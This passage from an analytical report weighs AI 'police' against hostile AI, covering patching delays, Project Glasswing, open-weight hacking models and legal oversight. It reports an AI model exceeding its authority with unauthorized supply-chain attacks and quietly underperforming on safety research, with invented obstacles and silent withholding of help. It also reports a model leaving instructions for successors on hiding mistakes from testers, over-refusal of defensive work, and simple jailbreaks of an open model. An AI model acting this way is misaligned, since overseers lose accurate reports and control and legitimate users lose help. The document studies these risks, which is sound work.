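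A patch protects those who install it, but publishing it may briefly increase the danger to everyone else, because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. For an attacker who learns of the flaw this way, the 60 days that matter begin when the patch comes out, and AI has not shortened them. The attacking agents in the experiment by Heldt and colleagues could read each defender's patch before responding, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built could use public security advisories.

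Attackers seem to be getting faster at exploiting software flaws. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws in which the median time from public disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The true change may be smaller, because if the years refer to when flaws became public, those from 2025 have had little time to be exploited late, which lowers the median. The analysis also doesn't cover flaws that nobody ever exploited. But even a much weaker trend would be a problem for an organisation that installs patches every few months.

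Better choices about which flaws to patch first may not keep attackers out. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) describes a simulation of five patching strategies in which attackers got into the network 47% to 59% of the time, depending on the strategy. The defenders had limited budgets and had to test patches before installing them. Attackers succeeded less often at later stages. Under one strategy, they got in 59% of the time but stole data only 18% of the time, so defenders who can't stop every break-in can still limit the damage.

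The Hack The Box matches left all of this out. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that real organisations face such delays. Their defenders, however, could change a machine as soon as they found a flaw, so the matches tested how well AI can repair a computer when it doesn't need permission.

Even the companies building the most advanced AI can be slow to fix known security flaws. According to OpenAI, its agents got full control of one of its machines on 19 July by adapting an exploit they had downloaded for an already public flaw in its operating system.

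Many break-ins don't need a software flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 took over the imitation technology company without opposition, every step relied on default passwords, reused passwords or ordinary administrative tools, so even the best flaw-finding AI would have had nothing to repair. A defending agent could have changed the passwords in minutes, as one partly did, but the organisation would first have to give it control of the whole network. The organisations that most need this help probably have the fewest people to supervise such an agent.

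### What this means for an AI built to seize control

All of these defenders were protecting machines they owned or had permission to change, so the evidence is most useful for judging whether defenders can keep a hostile AI out of particular computers. A prepared defender that controls its whole network sometimes can, even against an attacker using the same model. Each successful defense also leaves a hostile AI with less computing power to steal and fewer places to hide.

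Malicious builders may soon have AI agents as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities. Hugging Face could have evicted a malicious builder's agents from its servers in the same way, but nobody would have shut them down where they were running, and they could have attacked somebody else.

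An AI police force pursuing a hostile AI would reverse the roles in these experiments. If the hostile AI has captured a computer, the police AI has to break in and the hostile AI becomes the defender. Results that look bad for defenders, such as the attacking agents' 115 wins out of 117, could then favor the police.

A hostile AI would have fewer constraints when defending a captured server. The teams on Hack The Box did much worse once they had to keep their services running, but a hostile AI that captured a hospital's server wouldn't need to keep it working for the hospital. It could block every connection except the one it needs for its own messages. It would also have administrator control from the start, as the successful defenders on the practice networks did.

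The owner of a computer can disconnect it, erase it and start again, an advantage that neither the attacking nor the defending AI has. Hugging Face removed the agents by rebuilding its machines, without having to out-hack them. That doesn't help when the malicious builder owns the computer, and no contest described here tested whether a defending AI could break into such a computer.

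## Whether defensive AI can be trusted, and who would command it

An AI police force that could break into a malicious builder's computers could also break into almost anyone else's. The main objection to building one starts from this fact:

1. A defender able to beat a capable hostile AI is itself dangerous.
2. Nobody can yet reliably give such a system the goals its makers want it to have.
3. Building the defender may therefore add a second threat without removing the first.

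Some people who want defensive AI share this worry. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argues that people facing an enemy smarter than they are will need a helper that is also smarter than they are. But he warns that the helper could go rogue, either because its operators lose control of it or because one of them seizes control.

### Testing the objection

OpenAI's safety rules treat the abilities a defensive hunter AI would need as dangerous in themselves. The company calls a model's hacking ability "critical" if, with little or no human guidance, the model can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level, and it paused any work on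 Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by November OpenAI had concluded that two models it was releasing, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did reach the critical level.

Not every defensive AI needs to be able to break into machines. Hugging Face's AI helped the company recover without breaking into anything. The objection concerns defensive AIs that enter machines without the owner's help.

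Domingos would reject the claim about goals, because he thought people could verify that a machine respects the limits they set. Recent tests are evidence against his view. The UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises, and in 29.2% of runs it carried out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Astra sometimes carried on even after the instructions had prohibited everything they didn't list. In some runs it concluded that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

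OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these exercises, and the model may have realised they weren't real. But according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the company then cancelled the next version, partly because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority. Staying within its authority would matter more for an AI police force than for almost any other product.

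Some evidence points the other way. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Training can evidently fix a particular kind of overreach. But Astra did worse than Sol on the institute's test, so a perfect score on one test is a poor guide to what a model will do in another setting. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

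A malicious builder who wants to rule a country also needs an AI that follows his instructions, because one that ignores them could ruin the plan or turn on him. A builder who only wants destruction can tolerate much more disobedience than defenders can.

Even if a defensive AI adds a threat of its own, people may still be safer with it than without it. Suppose *p* is the chance that a hostile AI causes a catastrophe, and a defender would prevent a fraction *f* of those catastrophes. The defender reduces the total danger only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below roughly *p* × *f*. If *p* is 1% a year and the defender would prevent half, its own risk must be below 0.5% a year. If a hostile AI is already spreading and *p* has risen to 40%, the same defender could have a risk of almost 20% and still be worth releasing.

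These numbers are invented, but they show why a hunter held back for an emergency is easier to justify than one that patrols all the time. However, nobody would have much experience running it when the emergency came.

### Narrow, divided and advisory defenders

Keeping a defensive AI narrow is one way to make it safer. Engineers can thoroughly test a tool that deletes one known file, and such a tool is of little use to anyone who wants power. But something else has to find the file, and a system that can do so raises Vermeer's conflict between effectiveness and control again.

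The work could also be split among several systems. One might search for hostile AI, another might check the evidence, and a third might hold the only credentials for removing anything. No system could then do much damage alone. Splitting the work takes longer, and it fails if the systems make the same mistakes or if each leaves a problem to the others.

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would advise but not act. It would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. He reasons that a system doesn't need goals to predict whether an action will hurt people. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the harm, and a high estimate would block the action. Bengio prefers this to using the most capable agents as guards, because they might deceive people.

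Today's language models learn to predict what a person would write, and people sometimes lie. Bengio would label the training data differently, so that if a job applicant says "I agree with you", the system would learn that the applicant *said* so, which is true even if the applicant was lying to get the job. It would then look for the best explanation of why the applicant said it. Bengio admits that it isn't obvious anyone can build an intelligent system with no hidden goals.

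A predictor of this kind could check every move a hunter proposed. It couldn't block the moves of a hostile AI, because a malicious builder wouldn't install it. It might still help human investigators decide whether a suspicious agent is hostile. But people would have to act on the advice, and the hostile AI could spread in the meantime. Bengio also accepts that a very intelligent system under perfect control would still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

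### A defender that does its job badly

An AI police force could fail in four ways: it could do its job badly, an enemy could capture it, it could share a weakness with the AI it polices, or its owner could use it against rivals.

A defensive AI's bad work is hard to deal with if the AI hides it. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra kept getting stuck on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, which was about sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

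OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content. Only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work looked like safety research, and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 report at length, and IT之家's Chinese news article *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* gives more detail on the method.

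OpenAI looked for the source of the gap by leaving out some of the runs and checking what the model had written in its working notes, known as its chain of thought:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Open refusals, and runs whose notes contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| All of these, and runs whose notes contained even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

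Most of the lost work came from runs in which Astra had written some ethical doubt but no decision to do less. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the original cases as misalignment. When researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research, and it considers excessive caution the most likely explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests from employees' everyday use, Astra's notes contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user. These figures include only decisions that Astra wrote down.

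None of these tests involved defending a network, and 16% is also a low score, so we can't infer from them how often a police AI would fail. But a police AI would have to do many things that a cautious model might avoid, such as writing exploits. IT之家 describes a case in which Astra narrowed an analysis of how to exploit software flaws and didn't clearly explain why. A police AI that did the same might search half a network and report that all of it was clean. An open refusal would do much less harm, because people would know they had to send something else.

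Adding agents may not fix this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with another goal. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between treating enough patients and staying within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

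Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at three points, so the results do not show that teamwork consistently gets more dangerous as models improve.

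The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the finished version on real data, or to try to fix it if they saw it would miss sick patients. Once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a repair, 84% of the single agent's advantage disappeared. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained the results there less well.

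Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before the work began. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

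An AI police force could easily have the same problem. An agent that watches logins might notice a suspicious payment and leave it to the agent that watches payments, which never sees it. But the remedy gives one agent authority over everything, which dividing the defender was meant to avoid. It could also increase false alarms, which are already a serious problem. The repaired teams caught more sepsis largely by treating more patients, and a police AI that became more cautious in this way would quarantine more harmless software.

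### Capture, shared weaknesses and disloyal use

A defensive AI with access to a million computers would be well worth stealing. Criminals once used a program called Moobot to infect hundreds of home and office routers whose owners had never changed the factory passwords. Two other groups later gave orders to the same routers without having to build the network themselves. Hackers from Russian military intelligence used Moobot to install their own files and turn the network into a tool for espionage. In January 2024 the FBI used Moobot to delete the stolen data and malicious files, according to the Justice Department (2024).

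Moobot wasn't a defensive program, but any defender that takes orders remotely has the same weakness. The defender's operators could require several people to approve each order, which would make control harder to steal but slow the response.

Even a defender that nobody has captured may be easy to fool if it runs on the same model as its target, as was the case in some of the 2026 contests. A disguise that fools one copy will probably fool the other. A hostile AI could also leave hidden instructions for its pursuers, like those Palisade put in its honeypot for visiting agents.

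A defensive AI might help the AI it is policing if both are versions of the same model. Engadget reports that during its training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions for future versions of itself on how to hide mistakes or odd behaviour from testers. Using another developer's model for defence would reduce the risk of collusion, but only a few companies train models strong enough for the job.

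In the remaining case, the defender works perfectly, but its owner misuses it. A government could build an AI police force to remove hostile AI, then decide that "hostile" includes the software its opponents use to organise. LeCun's limit on jurisdiction gives little protection here, because shutting down a newspaper's servers also shuts down the newspaper. Engineering the defender to follow orders more reliably and resist capture by outsiders makes this problem worse, because it also makes the defender more useful to a dictator.

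### Who may authorise a removal

Laws and courts usually restrain whoever controls a police force, and American courts have already let the FBI delete software from other people's computers. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program, and left behind web shells, code that let them control a server from outside. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained at the end of March. A magistrate in Houston authorised the FBI to remove one hacking group's remaining web shells, according to The Washington Times (2021). The FBI sent the server a command through each web shell to delete only that file.

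TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* points out that the FBI acted without first telling the servers' owners or getting their consent, and tried to notify them afterwards. The Justice Department (2021) warned that the operation had not repaired the flaws in Exchange or looked for anything else the hackers had installed.

The operation against Moobot in 2024 went a little further. Besides deleting files, the FBI changed the routers' settings to block remote access and temporarily collected information about where their traffic was going, but not its contents. Owners could undo the settings change by resetting the router, but if they didn't also choose a new password, it could be infected again.

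A much larger operation followed in September 2024, against a botnet of more than 200,000 cameras, routers and other devices worldwide. A Chinese company working for the state controlled the botnet. The FBI took over the company's control system and used it to order the malicious software to disable itself. Someone tried to stop this by flooding the FBI's computers with traffic, but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

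These cases are good precedents for using a narrow tool, but weak ones for using an AI to hunt a hostile AI. In each case the FBI knew exactly what it was looking for, and the malicious software would accept its commands. In both 2024 operations, the authorities had also tested the procedure extensively beforehand. A capable hostile AI would probably not obey an order to delete itself. A judge can also read a fixed command before approving it, but couldn't review in advance the methods of an AI that invents them as it goes. The court would have to approve limits instead, such as the target, the kinds of machine the AI may enter, what it must never do there and when its permission ends. The order's effectiveness would then depend on how well the AI respected limits, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in this respect.

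Courts may be too slow as well. Six weeks passed between Microsoft's announcement of the Exchange attacks and the announcement that the FBI had removed the web shells, whereas the agents in Air and colleagues' experiment spread across four machines in under three hours. A court could give permission in advance, but without knowing whose computers the AI would enter.

According to The Record, a law Japan passed in 2025 lets the police break into hostile servers and neutralise them before any attack has happened, and gives the armed forces responsibility for especially sophisticated cases. Two commissions, one of them independent, must approve any action by the armed forces, though in an emergency the government may inform them afterwards. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* adds that the police must consult Japan's foreign minister before acting against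 a system abroad.

A government that consults its own foreign minister still hasn't asked the country where the server is. An American judge can't give permission on behalf of France, whose authorities assisted with the September 2024 operation. A police AI that has to follow its target across 20 borders in an afternoon would need agreements with those countries in advance. Without them, its intrusion could look just like an attack. A Chinese official who found an American police AI in a Chinese power station might consider it an act of war, as the players in RAND's exercise did when they blamed China.

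### Surveillance and concentrated power

In the same 2018 essay in Scientific American, Domingos warned that people living under an authoritarian regime could face "unprecedented dangers" from AI, because the government could monitor and restrain them as never before. Police forces were already using software to predict crime, and he thought it no longer far-fetched that a government might arrest people for crimes they had not yet committed. The warning comes one paragraph after his call for AI police, but he didn't connect the two, even though a force meant to find hostile AI before it acts has a reason to watch everyone who might be building one.

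Japan's cyber defence law lets the government analyse internet addresses, transmission times and strings of computer commands, but not the substance of private messages, and an independent board checks compliance, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*. This is a sensible compromise for ordinary hacking, but it would hide some of the best evidence about a malicious builder, because what he tells the AI to do is often what distinguishes him from a lawful customer. A free country will probably have to accept that any exemption protecting private conversations also protects him.

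Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists three dangers: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. A single worldwide AI police force would reduce chaos by concentrating power, and if it malfunctioned, nobody else would be strong enough to stop it. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* similarly warns that many defenders that coordinate closely might amount to what the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's book about an all-powerful state.

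### Several police forces instead of one

Bengio's 2023 essay proposes a group of research laboratories spread across several democracies. They would be independent non-profits, funded mostly by governments, with the sole mission of defending humanity against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. They would share their progress only with one another, so that attackers couldn't design around the defences. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, or one of the democracies collapsed, the others could respond with AI of about equal strength.

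Having more laboratories also creates more places where something can go wrong. If each had a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of producing or losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance of at least one failure among five would be 9.6% per year. Assuming nobody could contain the failure of a lone laboratory, five would be safer than one only if the other four could contain about four out of five of those failures. Sharing progress helps the laboratories keep up with one another, but it may also spread the same hidden flaw to all of them. The secrecy that protects them from attackers also prevents journalists and voters from seeing what they do, which is a problem for a plan meant to protect democracy.

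Bengio's laboratories are supposed to cooperate, but rival AI police forces may not. Research that Srinivasan and colleagues cite sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and AI police forces could suffer from all three. Two forces might each leave an outbreak to the other. They might also attack each other by mistake, since a hunter that breaks into machines and installs itself there looks much like the thing it is hunting. A French hunter that did not recognise the Japanese one would have good reason to remove it. Forces that learned to recognise each other might then overlook each other's abuses.

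Human police forces have similar problems and manage them fairly well with treaties, liaison officers and shared databases, and the 2024 botnet operation shows that two countries can work together without a common commander. This approach requires governments to agree on who the criminal is, but it is probably better than a single force, because a mistake or a coup in one country would leave the other countries' defenders in place. It works worst when the malicious builder is a government, since foreign forces would need that government's permission to enter its country's computers, and sending a hunter in without permission could start a war.

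## Restricted access, early access for defenders and hardened systems

An AI police force would have less to do if fewer malicious builders had capable models, and it would need fewer powers if the computers they attacked were harder to break into. It almost certainly couldn't protect people on its own, because it would usually learn of a hostile AI only after an attack had begun, couldn't see into the builder's own machines, and would have to stop nearly all of thousands of attempts.

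Three other measures could reduce what it has to stop:

- Restricted access keeps the strongest models away from malicious builders. The developer runs the model on its own servers and decides who may use it, and for what.
- A defensive head start is the time in which defenders have a new AI capability and attackers do not. Defenders can use it to repair the flaws that attackers would otherwise find.
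- Hardening makes the targets more difficult to attack, whatever AI the attacker has.

Restricted access and defenders' head start are both temporary, because other developers catch up and some release their models openly, but the systems that defenders have hardened by then stay hardened.

### How long a head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can afford the same capability and use it without a company watching them. The price is falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

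At that rate, a task that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $590 in two. This is an extrapolation. The tests covered mathematics, science and games, and a long attack on a network may not get cheaper at the same pace. Estimates also vary a lot from test to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.2-fold on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another, which would give very different results:

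| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2-fold | $56,000 | $31,000 | $9,600 |
| 13-fold | $28,000 | $7,700 | $590 |
| 24.5-fold | $20,000 | $4,100 | $170 |

Roodman and Bye report that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A new capability therefore gets cheaper fastest when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

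A low price does little for a malicious builder if the only company selling the capability is watching for people like him. Defenders' head start over him ends when somebody releases an open-weight model that is good enough. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks through a whole network, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models released during most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

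Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is six to seven months behind on cyber. The gap may have stopped shrinking, although Barry and AISI used different tests.

If prices fell 13-fold a year, a $100,000 task would still cost between $22,000 and $43,000 after four to seven months. A well-funded criminal could therefore use a capability as soon as an open model had it, while a prankster might have to wait another year or two for the price to drop. Defenders may have no head start against a government that trains its own leading models.

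### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the strongest models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments can't stop a dangerous capability from eventually spreading, so they should use this time to prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do.

Toner's reason is that the strongest model at any moment needs a huge cluster of chips, which a government can track, but any fixed level of ability needs less hardware every year. To keep anyone from getting an AI that can hack a power grid, a government would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large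 plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

She supports lengthening the buffer by having developers delay the open release of dangerous capabilities and having researchers forecast those capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a new model helps people do dangerous work. Much of what she would do with the time needs no AI, such as teaching the operators of essential services what attacks to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

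Toner expects that using the best models to defend against weaker ones will work to some extent in some cases, but only as one part of the preparations. Someone still has to build the stronger model into the software that hospitals and power companies use. She also admits that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

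She says that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. A malicious builder who wants to seize control belongs partly in each category. Breaking into a hospital takes a fixed level of ability, so hospitals can prepare for it. Keeping control of a country while the defenders' AI keeps improving would probably take one of the strongest models, which a builder can't easily get without a huge computing cluster or theft. Restricted access may therefore work longest against the most ambitious plans of a builder with little money, and only for months against ordinary break-ins.

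*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail what adapting would involve. It compares adaptation to climate policy, in which countries try to cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Controls on AI models are like cutting emissions, and they get harder to apply as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 took.

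Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation by the point at which it interrupts an attack. Suppose a criminal wants to use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, and courts could punish people who try.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff, flag suspicious emails and let very few people open its most sensitive files.
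- Remedy limits the damage after the attempt has succeeded. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the thief can't tell which to trust.

An AI police force would mostly be a form of defence. Fear of it might add a little avoidance, but it would do almost nothing to remedy the damage. For attacks on essential services, Bernardi and colleagues suggest remedies such as spare equipment, compensation schemes and plans for rapid repair, but they don't claim to know which would work best.

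### What early access has fixed

Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release publicly. In April 2026, it gave defenders a head start by sharing the model with about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*.

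By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

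Repairs came much more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches by October. That would be about seven for every 100 flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws and only 33 organisations had supplied data.

The record is worst for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a harsh review by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public records listed 37,966 findings by November and only 217 fixes. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

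The comparison with 37,966 is a little unfair, since nobody had yet checked many of those findings or told the maintainers about them. Going by the breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), maintainers had received reports of about 5,080 distinct flaws and fixed about 4% of them. Even this probably understates the repairs, because VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic had marked as fixed.

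Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Others received reports that were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at 34 reports and concluded that 19 didn't describe security flaws. Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but gives more work to maintainers who are already short of time.

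VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. I don't think it shows that. — 

A head start is supposed to let defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The number of flaws that go unexploited can't show whether it worked, because attackers might have ignored those flaws anyway.

Publishing a security fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the update. In an experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, identified the flaws, and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read the files of anyone who opened it. Mozilla had used its head start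 better than most, but its users were still exposed between the publication of a fix and the update. Thousands of new patches will help attackers find flaws to exploit unless the updates arrive almost immediately.

### Who was left out

In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects the most people per partner, but it leaves out small hospitals and local water companies unless they use a partner's software. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access to the most advanced tools.

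Since October, security teams and researchers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The lowest covers work such as investigating a break-in. The next allows authorised test attacks and is open only to organisations. The highest is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The Decoder reported that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with the usual restrictions and to approved defenders with fewer, and offered a special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. People outside the programme can be refused help with defensive work. In an example from OpenAI, the ordinary model refused to write a demonstration attack for a flaw that was already public, though a defender might need one to check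 that a repair works. Hugging Face ran into the same kind of refusal while investigating a real attack.

A government can also take access away. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Certain trusted partners got an exemption two weeks later, and foreign users regained the more widely used model on 1 July. Businesses in allied countries had lost access without warning, and France's president said European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

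Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best AI is becoming part of national defence, and that most countries have it only with another government's permission. They also note that most successful break-ins still rely on basic failings such as default passwords, which a country can fix without any AI model. An AI police force would be similarly dependent if a foreign government could switch off the model it ran on.

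### The dispute over open-weight models

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. In September, it announced that such models had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on a set of flaws in the Chrome browser's engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

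Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The safety group SaferAI had found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI describes the open release of a model that is very good at hacking as a persistent and irreversible risk, because nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, so agreement from AISI, which doesn't sell models, matters.

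People who favour open models argue that wide access strengthens defenders, partly because open models are cheaper. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes hacking tests by the company Vals on simulated business networks. An open model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, a model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks these prices give defenders a strong reason to choose open models. He adds that restrictions on closed models may achieve less than their developers hoped.

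An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines keeps its data private and also keeps control of the model, because no company or foreign government can withdraw access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one protection against another sudden loss of access, but warn that China could restrict its companies' future releases too. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

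Glasswing's experience is evidence against the general claim that wide access favours defence. Fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. An attacker can exploit a flaw the day an open model finds it, while a maintainer has to add it to a queue of repairs. The claim is stronger for organisations repairing their own code or investigating their own break-ins. Anthropic reported that businesses had used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they owned the software and didn't have to wait for volunteers to fix it. An open model could do similar work for organisations that no American company has approved.

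A delay before open release would preserve many of these benefits, provided defenders used the time. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that a society that has adapted well can accept more openness. But every developer near the frontier would have to agree to a delay, and GLM-5.3 came out while many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed.

### Proving that software is secure

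A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, whereas defenders who find and patch flaws one at a time never know how many remain. In formal verification, an engineer writes down precisely what a program must never do, such as read memory that doesn't belong to it. The engineer, or now an AI, then writes a proof that the program can't do it. A simple checking program verifies every step and rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI.

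Testing can't give the same assurance as a proof, which covers every possible input. A program that takes a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 500 years.

Proofs have taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that work by writing the proofs.

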